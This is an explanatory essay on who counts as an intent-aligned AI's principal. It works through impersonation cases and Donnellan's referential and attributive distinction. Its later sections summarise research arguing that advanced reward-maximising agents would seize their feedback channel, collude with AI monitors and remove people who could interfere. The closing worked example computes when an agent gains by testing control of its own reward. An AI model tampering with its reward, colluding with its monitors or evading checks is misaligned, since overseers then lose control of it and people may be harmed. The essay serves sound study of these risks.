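# Who the Principal Is: Identifying the Person an Intent-Aligned AI Should Serve

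## What does it mean for an AI to do what its principal wants?

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. One strand of it has a goal that looks modest, which is to build an AI that tries to do what some person or body wants. Such an AI is intent-aligned, and the person or body it acts for is its principal. Lawyers and economists already used "principal" for someone who hands a task to someone else, the agent, as a house owner does to an estate agent or shareholders do to a manager.

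Human agents seldom have to wonder who their principal is. An estate agent, for example, has met the owner and has a signature on file. An AI that pays bills or books flights has only messages, clicks and other signals to go on, and more than one person could have sent any of them. Calling such a system intent-aligned means that it has the right attitude towards its principal. This seems to presuppose that there is a fact about who the principal is, and that the AI's attitude is directed at that person.

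### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano gave the best-known definition of this property in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where an AI, A, is aligned with H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano calls H the "operator", but AI companies have since used that word for something else, so "principal" is safer. He models the definition on a human assistant, who is aligned with H if they do their very best to do what H wants. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the property the more specific name "intent alignment".

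A is a reasonably capable AI system. Christiano remarks in a parenthesis that if an assistant is too weak to recognise H or communicate with H, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. This is the only place in the post where he mentions recognising H, and he treats it as a minimum ability that A needs for the question to make sense.

Defining alignment by what an AI is "trying" to do makes it a matter of motive, and nobody is sure what the motive of a machine-learning system is. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system aims at whatever its training optimised it for, because evolution optimised people for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximise it. Similarly, an AI trained on Alice's approval need not be trying to please her. It might have come to aim at something else that went along with her approval during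 training.

He has even more trouble with "wants". He considers working out what "what H wants" means, and how an AI could act on it, to be part of the alignment problem, not a preliminary to it. He has explained elsewhere that he means an idealised sort of wanting, which is hard to define but closer to what H would want if told the important facts than to what H happens to say. Ordinary English allows this use of the word. A helper who fetches exactly what was on a list, but overlooks something that would have made the other person tear up the list, has misjudged what that person wanted.

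The definition is narrow on purpose. It leaves out competence and knowledge, and Christiano gives four examples of failures that an aligned assistant might commit:

- misunderstanding an instruction, or being wrong about what H wants at a particular moment;
- missing a bad side effect through ignorance of the world;
- missing that a side effect is bad through ignorance of H's preferences;
- building an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one.

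The last of these could be catastrophic, so an aligned assistant is not necessarily safe. Teaching the assistant more about the world, or about H, makes it a better assistant but does not change how aligned it is.

The definition also doesn't require H's wishes to be good. If H wants to deceive a business partner, an AI that tries to do so for H's sake is aligned with H in Christiano's sense, whatever else is wrong with it. Other writers have used "aligned" for a system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, and in their sense an AI that faithfully helps with something harmful has an alignment defect. Christiano concedes that a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because the broad one covers many more problems, which he considers much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. One can dispute that ranking (protecting people from being talked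 out of their own values may also be urgent) and still find it useful to have a word for the motive alone.

### Apples and oranges

Suppose H likes oranges, but A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop for apples. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on how we read "what H wants". Philosophers call the two readings *de dicto* and *de re*. Read *de dicto*, the phrase means whatever H wants, so A is trying to do what H wants but is wrong about what that is. Read *de re*, it refers to the particular thing H in fact wants, which is oranges, so A is not trying to do what H wants. Christiano, whose example this is, intends his definition *de dicto* and counts A as aligned.

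A little notation shows where the difference lies. Let "TRY[ … ]" stand for "A is trying to make it true that …". Then the two readings are:

*De dicto*: TRY[ there is some x such that H wants A to do x, and A does x ]

*De re*: there is some x such that H wants A to do x, and TRY[ A does x ]

Conversely, a machine built only to fetch oranges might serve an H who happens to want oranges this week. The machine satisfies the *de re* reading but fails the *de dicto* one. When H wants pears next week, it will still fetch oranges. An aligned assistant in Christiano's sense would make some effort to notice the change and would switch to pears as soon as it did. He adds that such an AI must decide whether to ask H about the fruit, weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It may misjudge that too, asking when it should not or failing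 to ask when it should.

The position of H in the notation matters more for identifying the principal than the choice of fruit does. On the *de re* reading, H stands outside the brackets. A's aim is simply to fetch oranges, and a machine could have that aim without knowing that H exists. On the *de dicto* reading, H stands inside the brackets and is part of the aim, so A needs some concept of H, or at least an internal stand-in for H, that lets it gather evidence about H's wishes and revise its guesses. By choosing the *de dicto* reading, Christiano made his definition tolerate mistakes about fruit, but he also made it depend on A having identified H. This is easy to miss in the apples case because nobody doubts who should receive the apples. It is a separate and harder question whether an AI that was wrong about the recipient would be misaligned or merely mistaken, as it was about the fruit.

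### Where the word "principal" comes from

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the classic economic definition of an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons, the principals, engage another person, the agent, to perform a service on their behalf and delegate some decision-making to him. Since the agent has his own interests, he will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal spends money on monitoring the agent, the agent may spend money on guarantees of good behaviour, and some loss remains after both have taken the measures worth taking. Economists call the sum of these three amounts agency costs.

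Agency theory concerns the agent's loyalty and assumes the contract has already settled who the principal is. This is so even in the case that interests Jensen and Meckling most, a company's shareholders and its manager. Shares generally change hands without anyone's permission, so the principals of a large company may differ from one day to the next. They can still be identified, because owning a share makes a person a principal.

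The common law works in a similar way. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), agency arises when one person shows that they agree to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. DeMott and Tan (2025), in a short account of American and English doctrine, add that the agent gains the power to change the principal's legal relations with other people. The relationship therefore begins with an act by a particular person, addressed to another.

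Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies both bodies of thought to software that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and groups the resulting problems under information, authority, loyalty and delegation. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The example raises questions about whether the agent may use any platform, whether and how often it must report back, whether it may pass work to other agents, and who pays if harm results. But it assumes that the instruction came from the user.

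Christiano's definition belongs to this family. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the problem of controlling advanced AI into two agency problems. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide, describes the first as the familiar problem of a sponsor who wants an employee to fulfil the sponsor's wishes. In the other, which Bostrom called the second principal-agent problem, a developer wants an AI to fulfil the developer's wishes. Christiano has said that he means his definition to be in line with this second problem, because it seems to be solved if the agent is trying to do what the principal wants. He sets aside Bostrom's methods for restraining an AI whatever its motives, such as locking it in a secure box.

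The borrowing came with a change. Bostrom's principal had a job description: the developer. Christiano's is a letter.

### An unexplained H

Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise and locates the imprecision in "trying" and "what H wants." He doesn't list H itself as a source of imprecision, and the post doesn't explain what makes someone H or how A is to tell. The interview with Filan uses pronouns instead of H, and they shift within a few sentences. The AI is trying to do what "you" want, then what "we" want, and the example of failure is an AI at cross purposes with humanity. The shift is harmless in a conversation about catastrophe, because an AI bent on filling the world with paperclips has failed you, us and humanity together, but it matters more when the candidates for H want different things.

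A fair defense of Christiano's definition is that "aligned with" names a relation between two parties, like "taller than", and defining a relation doesn't require specifying the parties. The definition covers alignment with whoever we substitute for H, whether Alice or her employer. This answers the complaint that it should have specified whose wishes deserve to be served. It doesn't answer the other complaint, because the aim is *de dicto* and so the AI itself has to identify H. Something in the system must represent H, and the system is aligned with Alice only if that representation is tied to Alice rather than to her telephone, her password or the last person who typed.

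Whose wishes an AI should serve is a separate question from what it means to serve them, and it has its own literature. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) objects that alignment is usually described as making AI act on human intentions or values, without specifying whose. The principal might be the user, the designer, the company, or someone the system merely affects. He treats misalignment as having three dimensions. An AI's formal objective may differ from the principal's true goal, the principal may be unable to see what the AI is doing, or the AI may serve one group of principals at the expense of another. A system could avoid the first two problems entirely and still have the third. LaCroix concludes that alignment is more a problem of governance than of engineering.

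He may well be right, but suppose the governance question is settled and everyone agrees that an assistant should serve only Alice. We still have to decide what counts as being Alice from the assistant's point of view.

### Identity, channel, credential

There are at least three ways to define the principal. A definition by identity makes the principal one particular person or body, however the messages arrive. If Alice is the principal, she remains so when she is asleep, locked out or silent. A definition by channel makes the principal whoever controls a given input to the AI, such as the text box, the console, or the button that delivers reward during training. A definition by credential makes the principal whoever presents valid proof of authority, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a signed token.

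The three definitions usually pick out the same person. When Alice sits at her own computer, types her own password, and writes in the box, the assistant serves her whichever definition it follows, and no test of its behaviour that day would reveal which one that is. The definitions pick out different people only when something goes wrong, as in the following case. The case and the table after it are original to this reference.

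Alice has an AI assistant with access to her bank account. She normally gives it orders through a password-protected app, though it can also receive text messages. Mallory (cryptographers' traditional name for a malicious intruder) has stolen her password. He logs in to the app as Alice and orders the assistant to transfer 5,000 pounds to him.

In another version of the story, Mallory is not involved. Alice is abroad, and her bag and phone are gone. She borrows a stranger's phone and texts the assistant to ask it to send her 5,000 pounds, but she does not have her password with her.

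In another version of the case, Alice is at home and has her password, but a robber is standing over her. She logs in and orders the transfer he demands.

| Who is the principal? | Mallory logs in as Alice | Alice texts from a stranger's phone, without her password | Alice logs in under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| By identity | Alice | Alice | Alice, but no clear answer as to what she wants |
| By channel | Mallory | No clear answer: it depends on which input counts | No clear answer: Alice types, the robber dictates |
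| By credential | Mallory | Nobody | Alice |

The definition by identity gives the right name in every column, if "right" means the person whose money it is, but it provides no way to tell whether a message came from that person. A text from Alice on a stranger's phone may be identical to one from Mallory claiming to be Alice on a stranger's phone. Alice is the principal in both situations, so accepting the definition doesn't help an assistant decide whether to pay. Under threat, H is clearly Alice, but what she "wants" is uncertain. With the robber in the room, she may sincerely want the transfer to go through quickly, though she would not want it at all if he were gone. Christiano's idealised sense of wanting was not built for this case and can support either answer. A helper who knew everything might send the money to keep her safe, or might stall and call the police.

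If the principal is whoever controls the input channel, then Mallory is the principal, because he controls the box. This result is unwelcome, since it means that an assistant that pays him is doing what its principal wants. The two variants show how much the definition leaves unspecified. If only input through the app counts, Alice is not the principal when she uses a borrowed phone. If anything the assistant can read counts, she is the principal, but so is every stranger who has the number. In the robbery, Alice types the input, but the robber decides what she types. Either of them could be said to "control" it, so a designer who defines the principal by channel will have to choose which kind of control counts.

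The definition by credential is the only one with a definite entry in all three columns, which partly explains its appeal to engineers. But Alice would be unhappy with all three entries. The thief is her assistant's principal, she is not when she is stranded, and an order given at knifepoint is treated like any other. Requiring *valid* proof, so that a stolen password doesn't count, brings back the definition by identity, because "valid" then has to mean something like "presented by the person it belongs to".

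A system that requires a password does not necessarily define its principal as whoever holds that password. The password may only be evidence that the user is Alice, the principal. The two arrangements look the same from outside, but they differ once the assistant learns that Mallory has stolen the password and is using it. If the password was evidence of identity, it is now poor evidence, and the assistant should stop and look for something better. If holding the password is what makes someone the principal, Mallory is still the principal despite the theft.

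One could also use several criteria to identify the principal. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of proposals for regulating AI agents, reports a legal scholar's view that one can identify an AI agent's principal by level of involvement, supervisory power, and the ability to control the agent's actions directly. This seems sensible for most disputes, but in Mallory's case the criteria favor different people. Alice has used and supervised the assistant for months, while Mallory has had direct control since he logged in. The test therefore needs a rule for weighing the criteria, and choosing that rule again means choosing between Alice and whoever holds the controls.

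*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) derives an agent's trusted purpose from the organisation that deploys it, its role there, and the developer's instructions and configuration, rather than from the user's request. The system then checks the request against that purpose. If the organisation forbade transfers to new payees, for example, the system would block such a transfer whether Alice or Mallory requested it. If the rules allowed the transfer, either of them could make it, because the scheme defines the user's intent as the objective expressed in the current request, whoever sent it. The scheme therefore limits what an impostor can order without identifying the impostor, and it assumes that the organisation and the developer are who they appear to be.

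Finally, a definition may leave an AI with no principal at all. The table's one example is Alice without her password, and that situation may be permanent. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), proposals for governing AI agents presume a principal who persists, keeps watch and can be found. The paper calls an agent "principal-less" if its principal dies or loses the keys. These two cases differ under the definitions by identity and by credential. If Alice loses every key, she is still the principal by identity, though she may be unable to prove it, but the assistant has no principal by credential. If she dies, there is no principal by identity, but whoever finds her password becomes the principal by credential. By channel, the assistant has a principal in either case as long as somebody can type to it.

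## If the AI mistakes someone else for its principal, is it misaligned or only mistaken?

Suppose an assistant that is trying to serve Alice receives a message in her name, asking it to pay 5,000 pounds into an account it has never used. Mallory wrote the message, but the assistant believes Alice did and makes the payment. It has failed Alice, though it isn't obvious whether the failure is one of loyalty or knowledge.

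The apple example suggests that the AI is only mistaken. One could treat a mistake about the sender like the mistake about the fruit, so that the assistant is wrong but still aligned. This could be called the competence view. The best support for it is that, for Christiano, alignment depends on motives. If Alice sends a genuine order on Monday and Mallory forges one on Tuesday, the assistant's motives are the same on both days. It would be odd if Mallory could make the assistant misaligned just by misleading it.

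Another argument that the AI is only mistaken proceeds by small steps. Alice asks for a transfer of 50 pounds, a fault on the line changes this to 500, and the assistant pays 500. This is a mistake about what Alice wants, the kind Christiano excuses. If Mallory adds the zero instead, the assistant makes the same mistake. Mallory might also change the account number, replace every word, or write on a day when Alice sent nothing, and it is hard to say at which step a false belief about Alice's wishes becomes misalignment. The mistake about the sender matters only because it leads to that false belief.

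This argument assumes that the assistant has beliefs about Alice. On the rival view, which we can call the definitional view, the argument must first establish this, because A has nobody to be aligned with until something determines who H is. If the assistant's internal representation of H refers to Alice, then Mallory has deceived the assistant about her. If it refers to whoever sent the latest message, then the assistant understood that person correctly and did what he wanted. Both descriptions fit the payment, and we can call it a mistake only if we have some reason to prefer the first.

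The only support for the definitional view in Christiano's text is a parenthesis about an assistant too weak to recognise or communicate with H, and that support is slight. He hedges, and he concludes only that the question of alignment does not arise for such an assistant, not that the assistant is misaligned. But his condition may apply to strong systems too. Even a highly intelligent assistant may be unable to recognise Alice if it receives only typed text, because someone else can type the same sentence, leaving no difference to detect.

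### Three ways to be fooled

Suppose the forgery is perfect. Mallory's message has Alice's turns of phrase, comes from her account, and arrives at the hour when she usually writes. The assistant has the same evidence it would have if Alice had written the message, and a devoted human secretary would have paid too. The natural verdict is that of the competence view, that the assistant is only mistaken. Someone who holds the definitional view can agree, provided that something, such as a year of genuine dealings, had already made Alice the assistant's principal.

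The two views lead to different conclusions if the forgery goes back to the beginning. Suppose Alice buys the assistant, but Mallory intercepts the package, sets the assistant up in her name, and is the only person who ever writes to it. It builds a detailed picture of "Alice", who likes boxing and owes money in Leeds, and every detail is true of Mallory. It seems more accurate to say that the assistant serves Mallory and has his name wrong than that it serves Alice and is wrong about everything to do with her. If so, the competence view is right only about errors that leave the assistant still serving Alice.

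Carelessness is harder to judge. Suppose the message came from an address that Alice has never used, and the assistant could have called her but didn't. Christiano expects an assistant to weigh whether a question about fruit is worth asking, and the same applies to asking Alice "Was that you?" If the assistant weighed this and underestimated the risk, it made a mistake. But if it never considered asking because it didn't care whether the order came from Alice, it wasn't trying to do what she wants. A single payment won't show which happened, but a series of payments might. An assistant that cares who is asking should check more often when the sums are larger and the messages stranger, even if it checks too seldom overall.

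Finally, an assistant might be unable to tell people apart at all. Some assistants of this kind still serve a particular person, although Christiano's parenthesis seems to fit this case exactly. For example, a secretary who can't recognise faces or voices might know that Alice is one person among many, and that someone else could pretend to be Alice without her noticing. So she agrees a code word with Alice, or gets a colleague to vouch for visitors.

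A program might use the same internal state for "a message has arrived" and "Alice wants this". It would then have no concept of an order that Alice didn't give. It seems meaningless to ask whether this program is aligned with Alice, but not whether the secretary is, because the secretary has that concept and lacks only a skill. Requiring A to recognise H therefore seems too strong. A needs to be able to register a difference between H's wishes and the signs of them.

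### "Alice" and "whoever is my principal"

An aim can be tied to a person or to a description that the person fits. *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (Donnellan, 1966) draws a similar distinction between two uses of a phrase such as "Smith's murderer". In the attributive use, someone finds Smith's body, sees how brutally he died, and says that Smith's murderer is insane, meaning whoever did it, without knowing who that is. In the referential use, a spectator at Jones's trial for the murder sees him behaving oddly and says that Smith's murderer is insane, meaning Jones. Here the description only serves to pick out Jones, and his name would have done as well. If it turns out that Smith killed himself, the first speaker has called nobody insane, but the second has still called Jones insane.

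Donnellan extends the distinction to orders. Someone who says "Bring me the book on the table" may have a particular book in mind, and then a helper can fulfil the order by bringing that book even if it was lying beside the table. But if the speaker has just heard that someone put a book on an antique table where nothing should be put, the order concerns whichever book is there, and nobody can obey it if there is none.

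A developer who tells an assistant "Do what your principal wants" may have a particular person, Alice, in mind. The developer is then using "your principal" referentially, and the assistant follows the instruction by serving Alice, even if the contract names her sister. If the developer instead means whoever the principal is, the phrase is used attributively and the assistant should serve the sister. On this second reading, if the contract is void and there is no principal, the assistant cannot obey the instruction.

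If the aim is attributive, whether paying Mallory is a mistake depends on how "principal" is defined. It is a mistake under the definition by identity, but not under the definitions by channel and by credential, because he fits both descriptions. If the aim is directed at Alice herself, paying Mallory is a mistake under any definition, because he is not Alice.

Christiano's choice of the *de dicto* reading doesn't decide between these aims, since he applied it to the fruit. In the earlier notation they are:

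*Alice*: TRY[ there is some x such that Alice wants A to do x, and A does x ]

*Whoever*: TRY[ there are some h and x such that h is A's principal, h wants A to do x, and A does x ]

Both are *de dicto* about the wish, so both allow for mistakes about what the principal wants, as in the apples example. Only the second is also *de dicto* about the person, so it also allows for mistakes about who the principal is. But it has the assistant serve Alice only as long as she fits the description.

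The referential use differs from the *de re* reading in a way that matters for impostors. *Donnellan's Referential-Attributive Distinction à la Russell* discusses the report "Keith asserted that Smith's murderer is insane." Read *de re*, this means that someone murdered Smith and Keith asserted of that person that he is insane. This reading doesn't capture the referential use, because it commits the person making the report to Keith's opinion about who the murderer is.

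The same thing happens with the intercepted package. That assistant has Mallory in mind when it thinks "my principal". If we report that someone is its principal and that it is trying to carry out that person's wishes, we endorse its error. We should say only that there is someone it *takes* to be its principal. Such an assistant would describe itself as intent-aligned, and its logs might look just like those of an assistant that really serves Alice.

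A system's labels and beliefs are poor guides to which aim it has. In one of Donnellan's examples, a visitor wants to see the man on the throne, whom he firmly believes to be a usurper, and asks the man's followers whether "the king" is in his countinghouse. The visitor succeeds in referring to the man even though he doesn't believe the man is king. Similarly, an assistant could keep filing Mallory's orders under "Alice" after finding out who he is. A speaker can also be sure that Jones murdered Smith and still use "the murderer" to mean whoever did it, if the speaker's reason for calling the murderer insane is the way Smith died. In the same way, an assistant can be sure that Alice is its principal while aiming to serve whoever its principal is.

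Donnellan was writing about speech, and the analogy only partly carries over to aims. He thinks the use of a description depends on the speaker's intentions, and we can ask a speaker whom they mean. A trained system's aims have no speaker behind them who could settle the question. The developers can tell us only what they meant, and training may have produced something else. Philosophers also dispute the distinction. Al Khalfa (2020) finds three separate issues in the 1966 paper, one of which is whether descriptions have two different types of linguistic content. We can leave that open, because we need only the claim that the same words can express an aim tied to a person or to a role.

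### Copying the goal into another agent

"My principal" also contains "my", so it involves a thought about oneself as oneself, which philosophers call *de se*. Suppose unit 7 doesn't know its own number and reads a notice that someone will switch off unit 7 at noon. It now has a true belief about a machine that is itself, but it has no reason to save its work unless it also thinks "that's me".

Whether an AI's goal names a particular person or refers to "my principal" matters when the AI is copied. Suppose Bob copies Alice's assistant. If its goal is "do what Alice wants", Bob's copy will still work for Alice, whereas a copy with the goal "do what my principal wants" can work for Bob. A company that sells the same assistant to a million people needs the second kind of goal. But if Mallory steals a copy of Alice's assistant, Alice would prefer that it had the first. If the assistant copies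 itself to get help with booking Alice's flights, a copy with "my principal" in its goal may conclude that its principal is the assistant that gave it the job.

Orders also contain words like "me". "Send me 5,000 pounds" is a request to pay the writer. If Mallory writes this in Alice's name, an assistant that believes him will send the money to Alice. To get the money himself, he has to add an account number.

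*Why you must maximize expected utility*, a post on decision theory, argues that an agent's goals should depend on features of the world and not on which agent is acting. In its example, Alice and Carol each have an AI, with the same programmed preferences and the same beliefs. Alice's AI has taken over the stock markets, and Carol's has seized the world's nuclear weapons. If each AI's preferences depend on whether *it* could blow up the Earth, the two have a conflict of interest despite their identical programming. Someone who doesn't want an AI to plan out their life should therefore want no AI to do so, not just the one carrying out the wish.

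By this standard, "do what my principal wants" is not a direction until we add whose assistant is running it. Two copies with the same goal may work against each other, as when Alice and Bob both want to buy the same house. If we restated the goal as a feature of the world, namely that every assistant does what its own principal wants, an assistant might neglect Alice whenever doing so helped two others serve their principals, which nobody wants from a loyal assistant. Two barristers can owe the same duty to opposing clients without making the rules of their profession incoherent. So the post's standard may be better suited to an AI that steers the world than to one that works for somebody. "Do what Alice wants" meets the standard in any case, since it refers to the same woman whichever machine is running.

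A similar problem arises for machines that learn their goals by watching people. If Alice looks after her own health, a machine could copy her goal as "look after my health" and look after itself, or as "look after Alice's health" and look after her. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour, normally gives the second result because it attributes the goal to the person. A machine that learns that Alice wants tea does not start to want tea for itself. The worry applies more strongly to the looser proposal that an AI should learn human values and adopt them as its own, since people value many things partly because those things are theirs.

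### A counterfactual test

One reader of Christiano's post objected that we have no good way to determine the intentions of a black-box system. We can at least ask what would make the system stop, and this reference proposes its own test for that. In the test, the assistant is carrying out an order it takes to be Alice's when it learns that Alice didn't send it. Nothing else changes, so the sender still controls the input and still has the password. The test is whether the assistant stops treating the message as a reason to act.

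A similar test applies to the apples case. An assistant that was buying apples only because it thought H wanted them will put them back when it learns that H prefers oranges. The words "only because" matter, since if Mallory's message was about watering the plants, a loyal assistant may keep watering them for Alice's sake even after learning who sent it.

An assistant that aims to serve Alice passes. One that aims to serve whoever is typing will carry on, and would stop only if it learned that the message came from somewhere else. One that aims to serve the holder of a valid password would stop if it learned that the password had expired. By varying what the assistant learns, we can find out which facts about the sender its aim depends on.

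An assistant fooled by a perfect forgery passes the test, and a careless assistant may pass too. The test can't be applied to a program that represents a message and a wish as the same state, because nothing would count as its learning that Alice didn't send the order. If we imagine the program able to distinguish the two, we are testing a different program. The test may reveal something about the assistant from the intercepted package, which might simply correct the name and carry on after learning that its correspondent isn't Alice.

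An agent that avoids finding out who sent an order can pass the test without being loyal. A bank clerk on commission who would never knowingly pay a thief may avoid ringing customers to confirm their orders, because he would lose the commission on any order he found to be fraudulent. An AI could acquire the same habit without scheming if its training rewarded completed orders and penalised only those it completed knowing they were fraudulent. It therefore helps to ask also whether the agent takes easy opportunities to find out, as far as Alice would want it to. This applies Christiano's point about clarifying questions to the identity of the sender. But the agent has to learn how much checking Alice wants, and Mallory can mislead it by posing as her and writing, "Please stop ringing me about every payment."

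An agent may also stop for reasons that have nothing to do with Alice. One that has learned to avoid blame may halt as soon as anyone mentions fraud. Its next actions are more informative, since an agent that was trying to serve Alice would warn her and try to get the money back. Testing is also difficult in practice because a tester can give an agent evidence that the sender is an impostor but can't make the agent believe it. If an agent stopped whenever anyone called the sender an impostor, Mallory could cancel Alice's genuine orders by making that accusation.

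The test can show whom an assistant's aim depends on, but it assumes that Alice is the right person, which has to be decided separately. If she has sold her business to Bob, an assistant that carries on after learning that the order came from Bob may be doing what it should.

### How much should "alignment" cover?

Whether paying Mallory counts as misalignment also depends on how broadly we define the word. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one commenter asked him to reserve "AI alignment" for the broad project of building AI that has good results, and to call his own topic "AI motivation". Christiano declined because he thought most people who used "alignment" already meant the narrower topic, and the word suited the common metaphor of pointing an AI in the right direction. The broad project could be called "beneficial AI", and the commenter agreed that, history aside, this would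 be the best way to divide the terms. Christiano also offered to say "*de dicto* value alignment" where precision was needed, because people had traditionally read "value alignment" *de re*.

Christiano and the commenter disagreed more over the older definition, which says that an aligned AI reliably pursues beneficial goals. Christiano had assumed that, as a research goal, this was practically equivalent to his own definition. He doubted that anyone could want a definition that ruled out every harmful subgoal, since meeting it would take near-perfect knowledge of the world. The commenter replied that "reliably" suggests a *de re* reading, because most people would call an AI that correctly brings oranges more reliable than one that brings apples.

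The exchange concerns mistakes about what H wants, but it also applies to mistakes about who H is. If alignment requires reliability, an assistant that pays Mallory is to some degree misaligned, however good the forgery. This standard is harsh, but it makes identifying the principal part of the alignment problem. On the narrow definition, spotting forgeries is a matter of competence, since a better-informed assistant is harder to fool. What the assistant's aim is tied to is a separate matter, because more knowledge doesn't correct it. An assistant whose aim is tied to the message slot will still pay Mallory even if it knows all about Alice, Mallory and forgery, and knows exactly whom it is paying.

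## What happens if the principal is whoever controls the feedback channel?

An assistant can get its goal from a signal as well as from messages. In reinforcement learning, which is part of ChatGPT's training, a software agent acts, observes what happens, and receives a number called the reward. It learns how its actions affect later rewards and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Suppose Alice rates her assistant's work from 0 to 1 with a slider on her phone, and the assistant acts to maximize those ratings. The assistant hasn't been told who Alice is, and it works for her because she holds the phone.

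The route from Alice's thumb to the assistant's software is a feedback channel. A designer who relies on it implicitly defines the principal, H, as whoever sends the reward, and what H wants as whatever earns that reward.

Much of the field assumes that a reward signal can express any goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this assumption, the reward hypothesis, among the field's dogmas. The hypothesis doesn't specify whose goal the signal expresses. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats it mathematically, both for goals that are the agent's own desires and for goals that belong to the agent's designer, and neither simply affirms nor simply refutes it. Alice is a customer with a slider, so she is neither the agent nor its designer.

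In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter trace the problem to 1933, when a pathologist named Thompson asked how to divide a series of patients between two untested treatments so as to cure the most. In this earliest version, the reward was a cured patient, so nobody had to send it. Alice's assistant instead gets a number from a phone. The hope is that if she sends high numbers only for what she wants, the assistant will do what she wants in order to get them.

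In the notation used earlier, a loyal assistant's aim has Alice inside the brackets. The aim of an assistant that maximises reward doesn't mention her, or anyone else:

TRY[ A's future rewards are as high as possible ]

While Alice holds the phone, the two assistants may behave identically. If Mallory steals it and gives high ratings for transfers to his account, the second assistant will learn to make them, and by this definition he is now its principal. If the assistant gets control of the slider, it becomes its own principal. Christiano's formula then becomes "A is trying to do what A wants it to do", which is true of anything that tries to do what it wants. The definition therefore still counts the assistant as aligned, even though it no longer serves Alice.

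Requiring H to be someone other than A would not be enough, because the assistant could hand the phone to a toddler who likes pushing the slider to the top, and the toddler would then be the principal. Requiring H to control the channel *rightfully* would bring back the definition by identity, as requiring a valid password does, because somebody has to say whose channel it is.

### The box and the camera

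Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent would probably take over its feedback channel. Cohen explains the reasoning in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, so that he can set aside the difficulty of measuring what we care about. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits from the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. He sees no clear way to skip this apparatus and tell the agent to improve the world, because nobody had shown him how to turn that sentence into a program that chooses actions accordingly. Language models now respond to such sentences, but developers taught them to partly with reward,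 so the apparatus is still there during training.

After some time the agent has at least two hypotheses about its reward. On the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number that the camera sees. Both fit every reward so far, because nothing has ever come between the camera and the box. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will then be the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis, and an agent that maximises reward will have no further reason to care what number the box shows.

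The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen's illustration is an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games, and can do well only by working out early on what brings success.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and so understands the value of information. Cohen expects normal progress in the field to produce such agents, though he has designed one for which this assumption fails.
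3. It doesn't consider the distal hypothesis far more likely from the start. A chess program probably would, since "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory on which a computer on Earth is simulating the game and someone could interfere with it.
4. Testing is cheap compared with what the agent might gain.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
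6. A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker opponent in any game that it can win. Here the opponents are the people who want to stop it.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the experiment. If the last two also hold, the result is a catastrophe, because the agent can always use more energy to make it slightly less likely that a comet or a person will disturb the camera. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would leave us no energy to live on.

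The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a variant in which the agent gets its reward when its camera detects a smiling human. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens, and might then eliminate anyone who could peel it off. The person in front of the camera used to control the reward by smiling or not smiling, but can now affect it only by removing the photograph.

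One of the interviewers suggested teaching the agent that the paper doesn't count by covering the camera now and then during training and marking those readings as invalid. Cohen replied that the mark must also reach the agent through some signal, such as a button, and that the data would then fit a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Enough exceptions of this kind might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent ever to consider, and Cohen would like someone to study whether that could work.

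He is more sceptical about using other AIs as guards. If they also maximise reward, the stronger agent can offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse. Alice's and Bob's assistants might be meant to monitor each other, but both could end up with a slider fixed at 1.

The third assumption matters most for identifying the principal. An agent that was sure its reward depended on Alice's satisfaction would try to satisfy Alice, and would regard a rating it had entered itself as worthless. But as with the passwords discussed earlier, a rating can be either evidence of what Alice wants or the agent's goal itself, and the agent can't tell which from its record so far.

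### What a test is worth

This example is original to this reference. An assistant earns an average reward of 0.7 per step from honest work, while seizing the feedback channel would give it 1.0 per step. It has 1,000 steps left. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the channel shows, and it tests this by entering the rating itself for one step.

Since every reward lies between 0 and 1, the test can cost at most 1. If the hypothesis is true, the assistant can gain an extra 0.3 on each of the remaining steps, of which there are still about 1,000. The expected gain is therefore

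0.5 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 150.

If the hypothesis is false, the assistant goes back to honest work and has lost at most one step's reward.

A credence far below 0.5 would still lead the agent to test. A test is worth running whenever credence × extra reward × remaining steps exceeds the reward the agent could lose, so with these figures any credence above 1 in 300 is enough. With a million steps left, the threshold falls to 1 in 300,000. A developer who wants the agent to trust the distal hypothesis must therefore make it extremely confident in that hypothesis. Shortening the agent's horizon is more effective. An assistant that looks only five steps ahead expects to gain 0.5 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.75, which is less than the 1 it could lose.

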